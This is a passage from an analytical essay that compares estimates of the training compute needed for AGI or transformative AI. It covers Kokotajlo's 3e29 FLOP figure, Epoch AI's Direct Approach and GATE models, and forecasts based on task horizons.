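| Davidson, alternative run | 2023 | 1e31 | AGI | 2020 | None given |
| A commenter's guess about safety researchers | 2023 | 1e31 | AGI | 2022 | Middle 70% of researchers within 2 OOMs |
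| Barnett | Early 2023 | 1e30 to 1e35 | TAI | 2022 | "Hard upper bound" of 1e40 |
| Barnett | May 2023 | 1e32 | TAI | 2023 | Standard deviation of 3 OOMs |
| Larsen | 2023 | About 1e29 (most likely value) | TAI | 2023 | None given |
| Crox | 2025 | 2e32 | AGI | 2022 | 1e35 in his conservative case |

The choice of reference year alone can account for a difference of an order of magnitude or more. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, Davidson's 1e36 FLOP is equivalent to 4e34 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. If efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year, as he assumed, the equivalent is 5e35 FLOP.

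### Kokotajlo's 3e29

Kokotajlo spent several months trying different settings in Cotra's spreadsheet and found that he disagreed with her most about the training requirement. He thought she had overestimated how much computation the finished network would use and how much of its training would need medium or long horizons.

In Cotra's formula, training a brain-sized network with a one-second horizon takes 7e30 FLOP. Lowering this to 3e29 without changing the horizon or the data rule would require a network with about a sixth as many parameters. That is a modest change, given that Davidson's reviewer thought 1% of the brain's connections might be enough. But with an average horizon of one hour, reaching 3e29 would require a network about 500 times smaller than Cotra assumed.

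In 2023 Kokotajlo entered 3e29 FLOP into Davidson's model as the requirement for AGI. He also suggested cutting the effective FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 2 and doubling the returns to software research. In the model with all three changes, AI could automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028. These results matched a story he wrote in 2021 about the next five years. The match shows that his assumptions are consistent with each other, but it is not independent evidence for 3e29, because he had that figure in mind when he wrote the story.

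Training the 2026 frontier model described earlier took about 1.3e27 physical FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has grown more than about 2.5-fold a year since 2020, that is more than Kokotajlo's figure of 3e29 in 2020 FLOP. The usual estimate is threefold a year, and the run didn't produce AGI, so the figure looks too low for automating all cognitive tasks, unless the run failed for lack of good data or feedback. If efficiency has grown less than about 2.5-fold a year, the figure is still possible.

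### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asks readers to imagine that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016. DeepMind could then have used 1e35 FLOP on a system like AlphaStar instead of 1e23, and OpenAI could have done the same with GPT-3. Kokotajlo asks what AI companies would have built over the next five years, and how likely the result is to have been transformative.

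One of its imagined systems is OmegaStar, a successor to AlphaStar with a network the size of a human brain, trained on text and a huge range of games. Another is a giant language model that works through problems by calling itself many times. The other three involve rerunning evolution in a simulation, searching for engineering designs in simulated physics, and building a working model from a scan of a human brain. Only one of the five has to succeed, and they would fail for different reasons.

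Raising the probability that 1e35 FLOP would be enough from 50% to 90% can lower a forecaster's median by more than 5 orders of magnitude. Cotra's median of about 1e35 means she gives this amount roughly even odds of being enough. If another forecaster gives it 90% and spreads that probability evenly over the 12 orders of magnitude between 1e23 and 1e35, their median is 6.7 orders of magnitude above 1e23, or about 5e29, which is close to Kokotajlo's figure.

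The argument depends heavily on the even spread, though. Someone could be confident in OmegaStar at 1e35 and still think that 1e29 would be hopeless. Kokotajlo asked critics whether a version with only 6 extra OOMs was much less likely to work or would face the same objections. A million times more compute may not help much if the main worry is that games teach the wrong skills, but it matters a great deal if the worry is that the network needs long experience. By Cotra's formula, 1e35 FLOP would train a brain-sized network with a horizon of four hours, while 1e29 wouldn't be enough for a horizon of even one second.

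A reviewer objected that the post relied on the feeling that a trillion is a very large number. Kokotajlo replied that a trillion didn't feel like anything to him, which was why he had described concrete systems. He admitted that he had spent little of the post arguing that these systems would be transformative, partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI. His underlying argument was that performance had been improving steadily with scale and that readers should imagine the trend continuing.

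The trend might also stop, as it arguably did for LSTMs. In the discussion of the post, one estimate put the chance that language models would level off within the next 6 orders of magnitude at about 20%. That would probably prevent OmegaStar and the giant language model from working, but it would matter less for simulated evolution or the brain scan.

In the hypothetical, companies also receive computers but no data. OmegaStar could generate endless games, but these would give it no practice at managing staff or diagnosing patients. Davidson's definition assumes that useful data are available, so the lack of data is a stronger objection to Kokotajlo's dates than to his compute figure.

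### Comparing networks with parts of the brain

Jacob Cannell went further in 2022. He ranked brains and artificial networks by the total computation they use while learning, and argued that this total predicts their abilities fairly well. He estimated that a human brain uses around 1e25 FLOP while a person grows up. Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from a similar figure, but she multiplied it by about 1,000 and gave the anchor little weight.

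Cannell's best evidence is that image models and language models had reached roughly human ability at some tasks with about as much training compute as the matching areas of the brain use. He argued that Cotra's method, applied to those tasks, would have predicted much slower progress. This is a fair challenge to her assumption that artificial networks need far more experience than brains do, at least for vision and producing text.

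Cannell expected AGI to need new algorithms as well as compute, and he gave any single training run of 1e25 FLOP only a small chance of success. His comparison doesn't show that this much compute is enough for AGI, and developers have since trained many models with more. The comparison is therefore most useful for tasks that networks already do well, but the training requirement depends on the hardest tasks.

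### The run with a median of 1e31

Davidson acknowledged that his median was higher than some people's, and repeated his 10,000 simulations with a lower distribution centred on about 1e31 FLOP. Open Philanthropy gives these dates for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks:

| Percentile | Median requirement of 1e36 | Median requirement of 1e31 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20th | 2032 | 2028 |
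| 50th | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80th | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054 |

Lowering the requirement from 1e36 to 1e31 FLOP brings the 10th percentile date for AGI forward by less than three years and the 80th by 26. Simulations with early dates already had fairly low requirements, so there was less room to bring them forward. The change therefore most affects people who thought AGI might take most of the century.

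In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson calls his own median "pretty large" but keeps it. He offers no argument for 1e31 and uses it in an alternative run to test how sensitive the forecast is to the compute requirement, so it shouldn't count as his second estimate.

A commenter on Davidson's work thought his default of 1e36 FLOP was far above what AI safety researchers believed. The commenter hadn't surveyed anyone, but guessed that the 15th to 85th percentiles of researchers' estimates would span 1e31 plus or minus two orders of magnitude. If those estimates follow a bell curve with that spread, fewer than 1% of researchers would choose 1e36 or more, and about a fifth would choose 3e29 or less.

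Others replied that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought that fear of sounding strange biased everyone else towards later dates, and that this bias was probably stronger. He preferred to argue about the compute requirement itself. That seems right, because neither bias is evidence of how much compute a training run needs.

### How the Direct Approach works

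Barnett and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach in 2023 as an alternative to comparisons with brains. It estimates how much training a language model would need before an expert judge could no longer tell its work from a person's. They assume that a model whose mathematics papers were indistinguishable from mathematicians' papers would be at least as competent as the mathematicians.

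The calculation starts with the Chinchilla scaling law for a model's average error, or loss, in predicting the next token:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. In its interactive version, Epoch AI uses central values of 306 for $A$, 411 for $B$, 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$.

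The part of the loss above $E$ also measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. A better model gives less away per token, so the judge has to read more. If the judge starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure, the number of tokens needed is about

$$k = s \times \frac{\ln 9}{L - E}$$

The slowdown factor $s$ accounts for people being worse than a perfect judge. In an internal poll, Epoch AI's staff put it at about 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of roughly 10 and 290.

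The last step is to choose how many tokens the model must write without being detected. The average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. For each length, the formula for $k$ gives the loss the model must reach, and the scaling law gives the least training compute needed to reach it.

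Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound because the method does not account for ways of building a capable AI with less compute. To get a central estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between 1e25 FLOP and the bound by five-sevenths. The table shows these steps with the central values and a judge who is 90% sure.

| Text the judge needs (tokens) | Loss above $E$ (nats per token) | Upper bound (FLOP) | After scaling down (FLOP) |
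|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.058 | 3e27 | 5e26 |
| 5,600 | 0.021 | 2e30 | 6e28 |
| 21,000 | 0.0056 | 1e34 | 3e31 |
| 222,000 | 0.0005 | 5e40 | 2e36 |

Making the text ten times longer raises the upper bound by 6.5 orders of magnitude. Raising the slowdown factor lowers the bound just as strongly, and Epoch AI calls this factor perhaps the most subjective input. The method replaces Cotra's guesses about brains and horizons with guesses about judges and documents, and the result is about as uncertain.

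Epoch AI also adjusted for the lack of transformative AI so far. It treated the arrival of such AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs get bigger, then updated on eight years of runs at 1e17 FLOP, two years at 1e23 and one at 1e25. Combining the resulting distribution with projections of spending, chips and algorithms gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57% chance that it would arrive by 2030 and a 9% chance that it wouldn't arrive this century.

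### Objections to the bound

The scaling law comes from models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP, so a bound of 1e34 extends it by more than ten OOMs. The effect of small errors in the exponents grows with the length of the extrapolation. Epoch AI gives each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05, and lowering both by that amount raises the 21,000-token bound by about 6.5 OOMs. The law is also based on general internet text. Barnett noted that other kinds of data have similar exponents but different coefficients, and suggested adding perhaps 2 OOMs to the estimate to allow for this.

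The training run behind the 1e34 figure needs about 9e14 parameters, three times Cotra's brain-based estimate, and 2e18 tokens of text. People have published far less text than that online. Synthetic text or recordings might fill part of the gap, but then the scaling law for human writing may no longer apply.

Average loss can also hide the errors that matter. A proof with one false step may look normal everywhere else, and a tired judge could miss the error. A perfect judge would eventually notice that the model makes such mistakes more often than people do, but the slowdown factor lets the model pass before a human judge has seen enough text to notice. If so, indistinguishable text doesn't guarantee equal competence, and the bound could be too low.

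A finished paper also leaves out most of the work behind it, as Cotra said of biology, so a model might write a convincing account of an experiment without being able to run one. The target is closer to transformative AI than to Davidson's AGI, which has to make a plumber's moment-to-moment judgments as well as do scientific writing.

Larsen argued that imitating people is an inefficient way to build transformative AI, so developers would move to something better. Barnett agreed that the method gives an upper bound and said his own estimate was lower. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training, which supports Larsen's point, though nobody knows how many orders of magnitude of compute it saves on the hardest tasks.

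### Barnett's 1e32

In early 2023 Barnett gave a range of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Kokotajlo entered both ends of this range into Davidson's model and got dates between 2029 and 2044. By May, Barnett had settled on a distribution centred on 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. He thought the Direct Approach justified a soft upper bound below 1e35 FLOP for text longer than a typical scientific paper. Because this was an upper bound, he subtracted a few orders of magnitude.

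He also checked the figure against recent progress. He estimated that GPT-4 had used about 3 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3, so reaching 1e32 would take about 2.3 more jumps of that size. Larsen thought two more jumps would probably be enough, but he counted each as 2 OOMs because he was comparing physical compute, which put his most likely value at about 1e29. They nearly agreed on how much better AI had to become, and much of the difference between their figures arose because Larsen's jumps didn't include better algorithms.

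Barnett's figure is closer to Davidson's once differences in definition and algorithms are taken into account. One way AI could count as transformative under Barnett's definition was by raising world output by more than 30% in a year. If AGI takes one OOM more compute than such AI, as Davidson assumed, Barnett's figure becomes 1e33 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. With 2020 algorithms, it would be 2e33 FLOP if algorithmic efficiency grew 1.3-fold a year, or 3e34 if it tripled each year. The difference from 1e36 then falls from 4 OOMs to between 1.6 and 2.7.

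### Crox's estimate from current systems

Davidson doesn't appear to have published a new median, but Crox discussed his own 2025 update with him at length. Crox estimated that the AI of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that training it took about 1e27 effective FLOP in 2022 terms. On Davidson's curve, going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 5.3 orders of magnitude more compute, so full automation would require 2e32 effective FLOP.

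Crox acknowledged that the evidence for the 2.5% was weak. METR had found that the best models matched human researchers who spent about four hours on small research-engineering problems, and AI researchers told Epoch AI that coding would drive automation in the near term. Neither result measures a share of paid work. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. In his conservative case, he combined 1% with a wider gap and estimated a requirement of 1e35 FLOP.

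Unlike Barnett's figure, Crox's keeps Davidson's target and nearly the same reference year, so it is a lower estimate of essentially the same requirement. But Crox treats the gap between easy and hard tasks as known. If the gap is as uncertain as assumed earlier, early success at easy tasks would lower the 1e36 estimate by only about 3 OOMs, to around 1e33. Crox also used AI research tasks to set the requirement for the whole economy, although Davidson expects research tasks to be somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole.

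The 2030 date that Alexander cites from Crox's review depends partly on this lower requirement. In Crox's version of the model, faster growth in effective compute alone brings full automation forward from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone brings it to 2032. Together they bring it to late 2028, which Crox pushed to around 2030 to allow for slower growth and other scenarios. Alexander's case for blaming slow growth rather than the requirement is therefore weaker than the 2030 date suggests.

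### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI, automation and economic growth affect one another. It keeps Davidson's basic idea that AI can do a larger share of tasks as effective compute grows, but users can choose how much full automation requires. To estimate how far algorithms could improve, it compares his 1e36 FLOP with the 1e24 FLOP a brain performs in 30 years. If AI could learn as efficiently as a person, the gap would leave room for 12 OOMs of progress.

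The model sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so a requirement entered there is in 2025 FLOP. Davidson's 1e36 is in 2020 FLOP, and it converts to 3e35 if efficiency grew 1.3-fold a year from 2020, or to 4e33 if it tripled every year. Entering 1e36 without converting it would raise his estimate.

*GATE* also allows AI to do every task before training compute reaches the stated requirement, because longer thinking can replace some training. By default, each OOM of training saved takes 2 OOMs of extra runtime compute. The extra runtime compute is capped at a factor of 1e5, which saves up to 2.5 OOMs of training. AI could therefore do every task after a training run about 300 times smaller than the stated requirement, although the hardest tasks would take 100,000 times as much runtime compute.

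Davidson's gap of one OOM between transformative AI and AGI may also be too small. In Epoch AI's simulations, growth could pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, but growth above 30% needed about 50% to 70%. On Davidson's curve, automating 50% of tasks takes 2.3 OOMs less compute than full automation, and automating 70% takes 1.4 OOMs less. If the true gap is 2.3 OOMs and algorithms have improved threefold a year, Barnett's 1e32 is equivalent to about 5e35 for AGI with 2020 algorithms. Almost all of the difference between Barnett's and Davidson's estimates would then come from their different targets and reference years.

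Those growth figures depend on how easily people can move to tasks that AI can't yet do. By default, people in the model switch without delay, which makes partial automation more valuable. The model also has a central planner who invests with perfect foresight, although in an optional setting investors are uncertain about the compute requirement and learn from results. Epoch AI reports that spending on compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time, before AI produced much return. A high requirement delays automation less if investors will spend this much in advance.

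Epoch AI doesn't present the results as its own forecast. It describes them in its documentation as conditional on the inputs, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. Ryan Greenblatt, in a review published by Epoch AI, found it unclear how the model handles declining returns to software research near its limits, or improvements in AI's research ability from more training. Both affect how soon developers would reach a given compute requirement, but neither is evidence about how large the requirement is.

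### Deriving a requirement from task lengths

AI Futures Project's 2025 timelines model starts from the length of tasks AI can already complete rather than from a comparison with the brain. It first estimates when AI could automate all the coding at a leading AI company, and it uses METR's time horizons only to forecast how much effective compute that would take.

Recent models have a time horizon of about a working week, and horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. In a simplified calculation that assumes coding is fully automated once the horizon reaches ten working years, or 20,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 500-fold. At tenfold a year, that would take about 2.7 years.

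The compute requirement this implies depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the 2026 frontier model used the equivalent of about 1e29 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. At the 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute used earlier, 2.7 more years bring the total to 6e31. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and physical compute grows as in the first case, the figure for the 2026 model is 1e31 and the total comes to 2e35.

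The date is the same in both cases, although the compute requirements differ by more than 3 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who relies on the trend in task lengths can therefore expect full coding automation soon without deciding whether the requirement is low or high. The absolute figure matters more if growth in compute or algorithms departs from the trend, because the forecaster then needs to know how much improvement each contributed.

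A horizon of one working year instead of ten would lower the requirement to about 6e30 in the threefold case. But METR's horizons are based on a 50% success rate on fairly tidy tasks, so a company might need much longer horizons before it could hand over all its coding.

This method's lower figure is for automating coding, a narrower target than Davidson's. AI that automates coding could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but the compute needed to train it is weak evidence of how much is needed to train an AI that can run a clinical trial or manage a building site. AI Futures Project extends the forecast beyond coding with separate assumptions about how AI's research judgment improves, but METR's tasks provide little evidence about that improvement.
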